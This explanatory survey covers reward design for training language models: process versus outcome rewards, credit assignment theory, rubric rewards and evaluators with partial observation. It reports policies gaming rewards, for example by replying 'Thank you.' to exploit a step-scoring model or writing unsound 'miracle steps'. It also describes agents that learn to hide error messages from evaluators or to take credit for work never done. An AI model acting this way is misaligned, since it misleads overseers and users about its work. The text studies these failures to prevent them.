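With a 7-billion-parameter model, the sum caused training to collapse at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps, and the best version scored 49.3. A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct scored 48.3 and took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

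But using the minimum did not remove the reward model's faults. In the table, a response that stopped after the three thinking steps would have a minimum of 1, better than the full attempt's −0.5. Cheng and colleagues' model learned a simpler exploit. At around step 270, its process reward rose while its correctness fell sharply, and it began to reply with phrases such as "Thank you." or with nothing at all. The reward model scored each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when no solution followed.

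Scoring more often doesn't help if the reward model can't distinguish good steps from bad ones that look similar, because those steps share a cell just as whole responses can. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained policies on competition mathematics using only step-scoring models and saw rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found that a step-scoring model trained without human labels was hacked less often, and usually less severely, than one trained with them, but hacking still occurred.

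Averaging the step scores is not a reliable fix either. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to an overall verdict led to a steady rise in both reward and the number of steps.

Rewards for the final result can counteract these exploits. Cheng and colleagues' best model, which scored 53.3 on average, also received a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of its training problems. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar benefit in training a model to edit video. When the weight on process rewards was fixed, process rewards kept rising after update 30 while outcome rewards fell, and the model often gathered evidence without committing to a final edit. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept the early guidance and reduced the hacking.

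## What is lost when one score covers many steps?

Step scores are expensive to collect and policies can exploit them too, so many developers score only the finished trajectory. The best-known case for step scores is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which OpenAI researchers had people label individual steps of mathematical solutions. A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on final answers. Later theory suggests that trajectory scores can carry nearly as much information as step scores. A policy's ability to use that information depends partly on how training divides the score among the steps.

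### Three ways to use a trajectory's score

Suppose a coding assistant fixes a bug in two steps. First it either reads the error log, which is worth 4 points, or guesses the cause, which is worth 0. Then it writes either a short report, worth 1, or a long one that wastes the reader's time, worth −1. The evaluator gives only one score, the total for both steps.

| First step | Second step | Frequency under the reference policy | Total |
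|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | Long report | 40% | 3 |
| Reads the log | Short report | 10% | 5 |
| Guesses | Long report | 10% | −1 |
| Guesses | Short report | 40% | 1 |

The simplest method gives the total to every step. GRPO does this with its normalised scores, so every word of a response gets the same credit. Suppose a batch contains one trajectory of each common kind, with totals of 3 and 1. Subtracting the mean gives the long report +1 and the short report −1, so this batch makes long reports more likely. Over many batches the mistake averages out, because a short report earns two points more than a long one whichever step came before it. Each batch also comes from the current policy, so no average goes out of date. However, the noise in individual batches slows learning.

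A second method gives each step the average total reward of the trajectories that contain it. A third fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in a trajectory add up to its total. Suppose in both cases the reward model scores a report without the assistant's earlier steps as input.

| Step | True reward | Average total of trajectories containing it | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | 4 | 3.4 | 4 |
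| Guesses | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Long report | −1 | 2.2 | −1 |
| Short report | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

The averages rank long reports above short ones. Long reports average (0.4×3 − 0.1×1)/0.5 = 2.2 because the reference policy usually reads the log before writing one, and short reports average (0.1×5 + 0.4×1)/0.5 = 1.8 because it usually guesses first. A policy that maximises these averages reads the log and writes a long report. That is worth 3, which is more than the reference policy's average of 2 but less than the 5 available for reading the log and writing a short report.

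This is the same failure as with a cell average. The figure of 2.2 is correct for the reference policy, which sometimes guesses. Once the policy always reads the log, trajectories with long reports average 3 and any with short reports average 5. Recomputed averages would rank the two correctly, but a frozen reward model still uses the old ones.

The fitted rewards avoid the problem. They are not unique, since adding a point to both first steps and subtracting one from both reports leaves every total unchanged, but every exact fit scores short reports two points above long ones. The totals determine this gap only because the reference policy sometimes combines the first step of one common trajectory with the report from the other. If it produced only the two common trajectories, rewards of 3 for a long report, 1 for a short one and 0 for either first step would fit the totals equally well.

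Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the second method *uniform reward redistribution* and the third *return decomposition*, and they connect the two. Return decomposition is slow for long trajectories because the reward model has to score every step to predict one total. Their shortcut scores K of the T steps, chosen at random, and scales up the sum. On average, the resulting loss is

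$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R(\tau)-\sum_{t}\hat r_t\Big)^2\Big]+w\,\mathbb{E}\big[T^2\,\text{Var}_t(\hat r_t)\big],\qquad w=\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where R(τ) is the trajectory's total and $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward for step t.

The first term is the ordinary loss for return decomposition. The second penalises the reward model for giving different rewards to steps in the same trajectory. If K equals T, the weight w is zero and the penalty disappears. If K is 1, the weight is 1, and the best reward for a step is the average total of the trajectories containing it, divided by T. (This assumes that all trajectories have the same length and that the reward model can represent any function.) In the example, long reports would then get 1.1 and short ones 0.9. Sampling 10 of 100 steps gives a w of about 0.09.

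The penalty also has a benefit. A dataset has far fewer totals than steps, so many sets of step rewards fit it, and some of them give a policy little guidance. The penalty favours smoother sets. Ren and colleagues found it crucial to their method's performance in tests on simulated robots. Some bias towards equal credit can therefore be worth accepting when labels are scarce, just as larger cells can be.

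### Averages that assume the old policy

Developers can also score a step by completing the solution from that point many times and averaging the outcomes. This average estimates the step's *Q-value* under the policy that writes the completions. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that using Q-values as step rewards can lead to the wrong policy, even when the values are exact and take the full state into account.

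Their proof uses a two-step problem. In the version below, a model first chooses one of two methods and then finishes the work carefully or hastily. All the reward comes at the end.

| Method | Reward if finished carefully | Reward if finished hastily |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Method 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The policy that supplies the Q-values chooses method 1 and always finishes hastily. Under this policy, method 1 has a Q-value of 0 and method 2 has a Q-value of 1/2. Finishing carefully has a Q-value of 1 after method 1 and 2/3 after method 2. The sum of the two Q-values is therefore at most 0 + 1 = 1 with method 1 and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 with method 2, so a policy that maximises the sum chooses method 2. It earns 2/3, although it could have earned 1 by choosing method 1 and finishing carefully.

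The score for method 2 includes credit for a hasty finish that the new policy never makes. Subtracting the average value of the current state from each Q-value fixes this. The difference is the step's *advantage*. Jia and colleagues show that a policy's total advantage always equals its true return minus the true return of the policy that supplied the values. In the example, the careful finishes have advantages of 1 and 1/6, and choosing method 2 has an advantage of 1/2. The totals are therefore 1 for method 1 and 2/3 for method 2, which match the true rewards.

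The result depends on adding up the advantages of all the steps. A policy trained to maximise only each step's own advantage would still choose method 2, because 1/2 is greater than 0. Summing can also go wrong when step scores are inaccurate, as in the training runs where models accumulated high-scoring thinking steps.

### When totals are enough

Return decomposition recovered the right ranking in the log-reading example. Jia and colleagues prove that it does so under fairly general conditions. Suppose developers have n trajectories from the reference policy, each with H steps and a true total between 0 and 1. They choose from a set 𝓡 of possible reward functions the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the recorded totals. If the true step reward belongs to 𝓡, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned reward $\hat r$ satisfies, for every policy π and ignoring a constant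 factor,

$$|J(\pi,\hat r)-J(\pi,R)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

J is the expected total reward without discounting. C(π) measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the reference policy does. If π does something ten times as often as the reference policy, C(π) is at least 10, and developers need ten times as many trajectories for the same guarantee.

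Step scores would not remove the need for coverage. Without them, the bound gets worse by at most a power of H, the number of steps, so by this measure outcome data are nearly as informative as step data. That factor can still be large, since doubling H multiplies the number of trajectories needed by eight if everything else stays the same.

The result is surprising because errors in the step rewards can cancel. A reward model might score one step a point too high and the next a point too low, and still predict every total correctly. If a new policy took the first step without the second, the predicted total would be a point too high.

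The proof shows that a policy that mostly visits well-covered states can't combine the reward model's errors in a harmful new way. What happens after a state depends only on that state, so the reference policy combines different ways of reaching it with different ways of continuing. If the error accumulated before the state varied a lot, nothing later could reliably cancel it, and the predicted totals would be wrong. Accurate totals therefore mean that the error accumulated before a well-covered state is nearly constant.

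For language models, the coverage condition is much harder to meet. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the reference policy picks between them at random. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, a policy that always makes the same 20 choices has a C(π) of 2. If the state is the whole text so far, the last state records every choice, and C(π) rises to 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues note that in this setting their condition amounts to covering whole trajectories. The same ratio applies to step data, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but neither guarantee is very useful.

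### Why a mixed cell breaks the guarantee

The other condition is that the set of possible reward functions contains the true step reward. This condition fails when a cell includes steps with different true rewards, because every function that is constant on the cell gets at least one of them wrong.

The tidying robot example shows that this can happen even with adequate coverage. The reference policy leaves hidden mess in 2.5% of rooms, so a policy that hides the mess every time has a C(π) of 1/0.025 = 40. A reward model that could score hidden mess separately would need about 40 times as much data to be as accurate on that policy as on the reference policy. But a reward model that puts hidden mess in the same cell as clean rooms will overstate the hiding policy's value by 1.9 no matter how much data it gets.

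Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, put a term for this kind of error into their bound. They study an agent that explores and receives a score for each complete trajectory. If the available reward and value functions can only get within $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the ones needed, the learned policy falls short of the best by at most

$$\varepsilon+O\big(C_{\text{cov}}\,H^2\log(T)\,\varepsilon_{\text{app}}\big).$$

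The designers can make the first term, ε, as small as they like by letting the agent explore for long enough. $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single set of data could cover every policy, and T is the number of rounds of exploration. The second term doesn't shrink as the agent explores. If a clean room (worth 1) and a hidden mess (worth −1) get the same score, that score is off by at least 1 for one of them, so $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is at least half of the full range of rewards, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

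The same paper proves that, in general, outcome data can work about as well as step data only when coverage is good. It constructs two-step problems in which the agent already knows how actions lead to states and the reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of trajectories an agent needs grows roughly as d² with step scores, but exponentially in d with only totals. The reward function has a particular form that makes these problems easy with step scores, and adding the two steps together destroys that form.

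Chen and colleagues also warn against learning the reward first and then using it to explore, which is close to how developers usually use reward models. In their worst case, errors in the reward keep the agent in places where it learns nothing new, so it never finds a good policy. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and long-term values together.

### Scores for segments

An evaluator can score *segments* of a trajectory, a middle option between one score for the whole trajectory and one for each step. For example, annotators might watch a recorded drive in short clips and rate how the car handled each junction. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study how much it helps to divide a trajectory of H steps into m equal segments. They measure *regret*, the total reward that an agent loses while learning because it doesn't follow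 the best policy from the start.

What is lost depends on the form of the score. With summed feedback, the evaluator reports each segment's total reward, plus some noise from every step. With yes-or-no feedback, the evaluator gives a thumbs up with probability σ(x), where x is the segment's total reward and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model.

With summed feedback, the number of segments, m, has little effect on regret. Du and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret grows with √(HK), where K is the number of trajectories, and depends on m only through logarithms. More segments provide more scores, but each score covers fewer steps. These two effects cancel when estimating the total for the whole trajectory, which is what regret depends on.

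The number of segments matters a great deal when feedback is yes-or-no. Suppose two trajectories have total rewards of 10 and 8. With one verdict per trajectory, the chances of a thumbs up are 99.995% and 99.97%, and it would take thousands of verdicts to tell them apart. If the reward is spread evenly over ten segments, the chances per segment are 73% and 69%. The sigmoid that converts reward into these chances is nearly flat at high totals, so long segments almost always get the same verdict.

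The effect on regret is exponential. If no step's reward exceeds r_max in size, the regret bound contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

and Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended both results to problems with too many states to list, in which rewards are weighted sums of d known features. With yes-or-no feedback, their lower limit on regret is proportional to the exponential factor times d√(Km). The table shows how the parts that depend on m change for trajectories of 100 steps with an r_max of 0.5.

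| Segments (m) | Steps per segment | Exponential factor | Exponential factor × √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 148 | 332 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.2 | 38.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions. Going from one segment to ten removes nearly all of the exponential factor, and going from 20 segments to 100 changes the lower limit very little.

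Experiments by Du and colleagues on simulated problems, with the same trajectory length and r_max, agree with the theory. Regret rose very steeply with yes-or-no feedback as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1, but barely changed with summed feedback, apart from a slight fall when there were many segments. The problems had only nine states for yes-or-no feedback and three for summed feedback.

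Equal segments may not seem the best choice, since some parts of a trajectory matter more than others. Liu, Wang and colleagues let the algorithm decide where to cut each trajectory after seeing it. Their regret bound was lowest for equal segments, and choosing the cuts to suit the states visited could improve it only by logarithmic factors. The exponential explains why. In their bound, a segment of length ℓ contributes

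$$e^{\ell r_{\max}}+e^{-\ell r_{\max}}+2,$$

and the longest segment dominates the sum. Dividing 20 steps with an r_max of 0.5 into two segments of 10 gives a sum of about 301. Segments of 15 and 5 give about 1,824. The bound grows with the square root of this sum, so the unequal division makes it about 2.5 times as large.

This finding compares upper bounds for yes-or-no feedback, so it doesn't prove that a clever choice of segments can never help. It also assumes that evaluators judge every segment equally reliably. People may judge a complete manoeuvre, such as parking, more reliably than a clip that stops halfway through.

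Pairwise comparisons have the same flat curve as yes-or-no verdicts. Jia and colleagues extend their guarantee to Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories, but the bound grows by a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 110,000 when V is 5. A single comparison between two long trajectories can therefore lose far more information than a single numerical total.

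These results all concern how efficiently an agent can learn the true reward from scores that reflect it. In the problems Du and colleagues study, every combination of state and action has its own reward, so there are no mixed cells. By contrast, a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't measure the true total reward if designers also care whether the reasoning is sound. Dividing the result of that check among the steps can't add the missing information about the reasoning.

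### Wrong steps in right answers

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an answer's score disagrees with the quality of its steps. Another model judged each step in 1,000 random solutions to mathematics problems by the language model Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with the wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were right. Training on the answer would reward those wrong steps and penalise those right ones.

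These percentages overstate the damage to training in one respect, because mistaken credit for individual steps can average out, as with the long reports. A sound step that often leads to the right answer gains credit over many samples, even if it sometimes appears in failed solutions. But a wrong step that doesn't reduce the chance of a right answer gets no penalty on average, however many samples training uses.

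Xie and colleagues compared two ways of using a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria written for a particular problem. In an existing method, Rubrics as Rewards, a model checks a solution against the list, and the results are combined into one score for the whole solution. In their own method, the model identifies which step each criterion applies to. The criteria describe good standard practice, known mistakes or exceptional insights, and a step's rubric score is the sum of the credits and penalties assigned to it.

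Training then combines this score with the result of the answer check. If solution i has an outcome reward of $r_i$ and its step k has a rubric score of $d_{k,i}$, every word in that step gets the credit

$$\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome rewards across solutions to the same problem, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are those of the rubric scores for step k.

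Suppose two of four solutions have the right answer, so their outcome terms are +1 and the others' are −1. At the second step, three solutions have a rubric score of 0.2, and the fourth makes a known mistake and scores −0.6. The rubric terms are then about 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the mistake is in a solution with the right answer, the step's total credit is −0.73, so training discourages it. A sound second step in a solution with the wrong answer gets −0.42, so training still discourages it, but less than it would with the outcome term alone.

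The method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4 before training, 67.3 after training with a strong method that used only outcomes, 69.0 with one rubric score per solution and 72.5 with step scores. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 73.1 with one rubric score per solution and 75.8 with step scores.

If a single score loses more when it covers more steps, the gains should be larger on problems with longer solutions. This was true for the smaller model, where the gain over whole-solution rubric scores was 5.8 points on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems where solutions averaged 3.6 steps, and zero on Minerva, where they averaged 1.6. But the larger model gained 0.8 points on AIME 2025 and 6.6 on Minerva, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

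The researchers also looked at the reasoning itself. They counted a solution as faithful if its answer and every step were correct. On AIME 2025, 10 of 29 usable solutions (34.5%) were faithful with one rubric score, compared with 14 of 30 (46.7%) with step scores. Two of the twelve solutions with right answers contained a wrong step with one rubric score, compared with none of the fourteen with step scores. The test used only one attempt at each of 30 problems, so the difference in faithful shares could easily be chance.

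The evidence on repetitive self-correction is stronger, because it comes from 960 solutions per model. A solution counted as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, started again from the first step, repeated a step's heading, or had duplicates for more than 10% of its paragraphs. Solutions looped 48.1% of the time with one rubric score and 26.5% of the time with step scores. Xie and colleagues argue that rubrics reward visible effort such as rechecking, so a model can raise a whole-solution score by rechecking repeatedly.

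The untrained model looped even more often, in 56.8% of solutions, which complicates this account. But it averaged only 0.9 self-correction phrases per solution, compared with 25.4 after training with one rubric score and 14.8 with step scores. Training on a single rubric score therefore seems to have replaced one kind of repetition with another, and step scores reduced the new kind without eliminating it.

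In another experiment, removing the normalisation across solutions reduced average accuracy to 56.8, and the model began writing each solution as a single step. Merging the rubric and outcome rewards before normalising them lowered accuracy by only half a point.

### Miracle steps

A solution can also reach the right answer because of a wrong step. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then examined solutions that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning and sorted the faults into six types.

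| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Applying an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
| Reaching the right number by coincidence | 22 |
| Inferring a general rule from a few cases | 21 |
| Miracle step | 21 |
| Making an unproven assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Making an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 is an example of coincidence. A *miracle step* is a jump to a correct result that the earlier steps don't support. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for n = 1 and presented it as the only solution.

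To find out where such answers come from, the researchers had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems where the model had produced miracle steps and 63% of problems where its solutions had other faults. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many of these answers before reinforcement learning began, but they describe the link between memorisation and miracle steps as a correlation.

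Outcome training gives a correct answer the same reward whether the policy recalled it or derived it, so it favours recall wherever recall is more reliable. Accuracy can then rise while the policy shifts towards solutions that would fail on unfamiliar problems.

The proposed remedy is a reward model that scores the entire solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the rubrics and provided example scores. The researchers then repeated the training with the reward model's scores in place of the outcome reward and kept everything else the same.

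Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Unchecked operations fell from 232 to 113, and unproven assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this rise to longer and more complete derivations, which have more places to make a mistake.

The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning and had also helped to define the reward. Its judgements agreed closely with those of human experts and showed no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The researchers couldn't separate the benefit of using rubrics from that of learning from a stronger model.

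This reward still gives one score to the whole solution and, unlike the reward of Xie and colleagues, doesn't identify which step was wrong. Most miracle steps disappeared anyway, because the score separated sound solutions from unsound ones that reached the same answer. The outcome reward had led to miracle steps mainly because it didn't measure whether the reasoning was sound, and much less because it covered many steps.

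The new score is also imperfect. Among correct answers, 98.2% of those the rubric reward model scored 0 had unsound reasoning, but so did 17.6% of those it scored 10. Its top score therefore still groups sound and unsound reasoning together, though the group was much less mixed than under the old score when this was measured. The researchers kept the reward model fixed during training and warn that its scores may become less accurate as the policy changes.

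## What does a policy learn from an evaluator who sees only part of its behaviour?

The outcome reward that led to miracle steps ignored the reasoning by design. Human evaluators can miss equally important information, because much of what an AI system does is hidden from them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback.

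In Lang and colleagues' model of this problem, trajectories that look the same to the evaluator form a cell, and the evaluator's beliefs determine the weights for the average.

### Scores based on beliefs

The agent in this model sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log. Write o(τ) for what the evaluator sees of a trajectory τ, and B(τ′ | o) for the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory τ′ after seeing o. If G(τ) is the true return, the *observation return* is

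$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid o(\tau))\,G(\tau').$$

The evaluator compares pairs of observations and chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry model, using these believed averages as scores. Developers then fit a reward model as if the evaluator had seen everything. If each trajectory always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, the fit recovers the observation return up to a constant. Unlike in the earlier coding example, comparisons don't distort the average here, because the evaluator averages before choosing.

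Training therefore maximises a policy's *observed value* instead of its true value, J(π):

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)].$$

The observation return equals the cell average when the evaluator's beliefs are right for the reference policy. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the model also covers averages that were wrong before training began.

### Hiding error messages

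In the main example of Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10, but a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure loses a further r points because the user would rather know about it.

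A log that mentions only the drivers has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of b, this log scores 1 − b(5 + r). A visible failure after installing the drivers scores 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding errors therefore pays whenever

$$b<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With r = 1, the incentive disappears only when the evaluator is more than 83% sure that the log omits a failure. In simulations, the learned behaviour switched exactly at the threshold this formula gives.

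The table shows two cases with r = 1. In one, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator's suspicion, b, is 50%. In the other, it installs successfully 10% of the time and b is 90%.

| After installing the drivers | True value, 50% success | Observed value, b = 50% | True value, 10% success | Observed value, b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
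| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training produces an agent that hides errors, although showing them is better. This can happen even if the evaluator suspects hidden failures at exactly the right rate for the reference policy. Suppose half of that policy's drivers-only logs conceal a failure, so their true average is −2. The trained agent never stops after installing the drivers, so all of its drivers-only logs conceal a failure. Their true average falls to −5 while their score stays at −2, which is a within-cell shift.

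In the second case, CUDA is so unlikely to install that the agent should stop. But a suspicious evaluator scores the log from stopping even lower than a visible failure, so training favours trying the installation openly, which lowers the true reward by 3.5 points.

Training would not favour stopping, however suspicious the evaluator was. An agent that hides its errors produces either the same log as an agent that stops or a visible success. Hiding therefore always has the higher observed value if the installation has any chance of succeeding. The tidying robot's average had the same problem.

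Changing how the evaluator answers comparisons may not help either. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions and three outcomes, two of which look the same to the evaluator. The first action always leads to the worse of the two matching outcomes. The second action, which is the best, usually leads to the better one but occasionally leads to the third outcome. The third action always leads to the third outcome. If the matching outcomes score higher than the third, training picks the first action, and if they score lower, it picks the third action. Training never picks the best action unless the scores tie.

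### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe these failures, Lang and colleagues separate the evaluator's error on each trajectory into overestimation and underestimation:

$$E^+(\tau)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G(\tau)\big),\qquad E^-(\tau)=\max\big(0,\,G(\tau)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big).$$

A bar over either symbol denotes its average over a policy's trajectories. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher observed value. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

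Hiding errors in the first case is deceptive inflation because, compared with showing them, it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the observed value from 3.5 to 4.5. Installing openly in the second case is overjustification because, compared with stopping, it removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5.

Overjustification gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but it uses time or effort that the policy could have spent better. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about that work, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

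Theorem 4.5 shows that these two categories cover every failure of this kind, assuming that a given trajectory always produces the same observation. If a policy π_obs maximises observed value but not true value, and a policy π* maximises true value but not observed value, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is nonzero on any trajectory, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

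$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is larger for π_obs than for π*, because π_obs has a higher observed value and a lower true value. The left-hand side must be larger too, so

$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]>0.$$

At least one bracket is therefore positive. If overestimation has risen, so has observed value, which is deceptive inflation. If underestimation has fallen, so has true value, which is overjustification.

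The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they occur or how bad they are. It also compares π_obs with the best possible policy rather than the initial policy, so a policy can show deceptive inflation and still improve on the one training started from.

Misleading the evaluator is also different from performing badly. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the selected action looks better than it is but is still the best available. In another case, the selected action is better than it looks, but the policy learns to avoid a much better one because evaluators can't tell it apart from a disastrous one.

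### An evaluator who knew the policy

These problems would disappear if the evaluator knew which policy had produced each log, knew how the environment works, and reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues prove that every policy's observed value would then equal its true value. Such an evaluator weights the members of each cell by how often that particular policy produces them, so averaging over the policy's logs gives its true value.

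In the 50% case, an evaluator who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors would treat every drivers-only log as a hidden failure, worth −5. The agent's observed value would be 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is correct. An evaluator who knew that the agent always stops would score the same log at 1. Showing errors, at 3.5, would then be better than either hiding them or stopping.

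This requires two scores for the same log, and an ordinary reward model whose only input is the log can give it only one. Training also changes the policy after the evaluators give feedback, and even with fresh feedback they would have to work out what the new policy does when they can't see it. A person who knew all the policy's probabilities and their consequences could calculate its value without reading any logs, but people evaluate behaviour because they don't have this knowledge.

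### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

A more modest remedy is to account for the evaluator's beliefs when learning the true return from their choices. If an evaluator believed that the agent had stopped early when it had actually failed out of view, a learner given that belief can attribute the positive feedback to stopping early.

Lang and colleagues ask how much this could achieve with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the beliefs. Let **B** be the operation that turns true returns into the evaluator's averages, and let **Γ** be the operation that adds up the rewards of the states in a trajectory. Theorem 5.2 states that a return function G̃ explains the evaluator's choices exactly if and only if

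$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\mathbf\Gamma,$$

where c is a constant. The kernel, ker **B**, contains the changes in return that average to zero, by the evaluator's beliefs, for every observation. The image, im **Γ**, contains the return functions that some reward for individual states can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the *ambiguity*. The constant has no effect on which policy is best, but the ambiguity can.

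In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks these two cases are equally likely, adding 20 points to successes with suppression and subtracting 20 from successes without it leaves the average reward for that log unchanged, so no comparison can rule out the altered reward function. With a 50% success rate, the change raises the expected reward for hiding errors from 3 to 13 and lowers the expected reward for showing them from 3.5 to −6.5. Because of this ambiguity, a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs could still train the agent to hide errors.

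In another example there is no ambiguity. The agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical computing. A normal installation logs only errors, so a successful one looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can also request a detailed log, which the user finds annoying. Suppose half of installations succeed, NumPy is worth 5 points, a failure subtracts 1, and the detailed log subtracts 1 when the installation succeeds. The table gives values relative to stopping after Python, where b is the probability that the evaluator assigns to a successful normal installation when the log mentions only Python.

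| After installing Python | True value | Observed value, b = 10% | Observed value, b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy with the normal log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In this example, ordinary training never teaches the agent to produce the normal log. The agent learns to produce the detailed log when the evaluator is distrustful, but when the evaluator is trusting, it learns to stop and take credit for an installation it never attempted.

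A learner that knows b can find the right answer. Evaluators can see failed installations both with and without Python, and the difference between their returns gives the value of Python alone, which is also the value of stopping after it. When b is 10%, the Python-only log scores 0.5 more than this value. The learner can attribute the extra 0.5 to the 10% chance of a quiet success, which must therefore be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points.

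The assumed beliefs don't have to be perfect. Theorem 5.4 states that if there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is at most a sufficiently small ρ, then the error in the inferred return is at most

$$\rho\,\|G\|\,Q,$$

where Q depends on **B** and is large when some differences in return barely affect the evaluator's averages. The NumPy example shows why this matters. If b is really 10% but the learner assumes 20%, it infers that a quiet success is worth 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 points. It then values the normal log at 0.75, below the detailed log's 1.5, and chooses the wrong policy. Any assumed value above 12.5% leads to the same mistake. If b is really 90%, assuming 80% does no harm.

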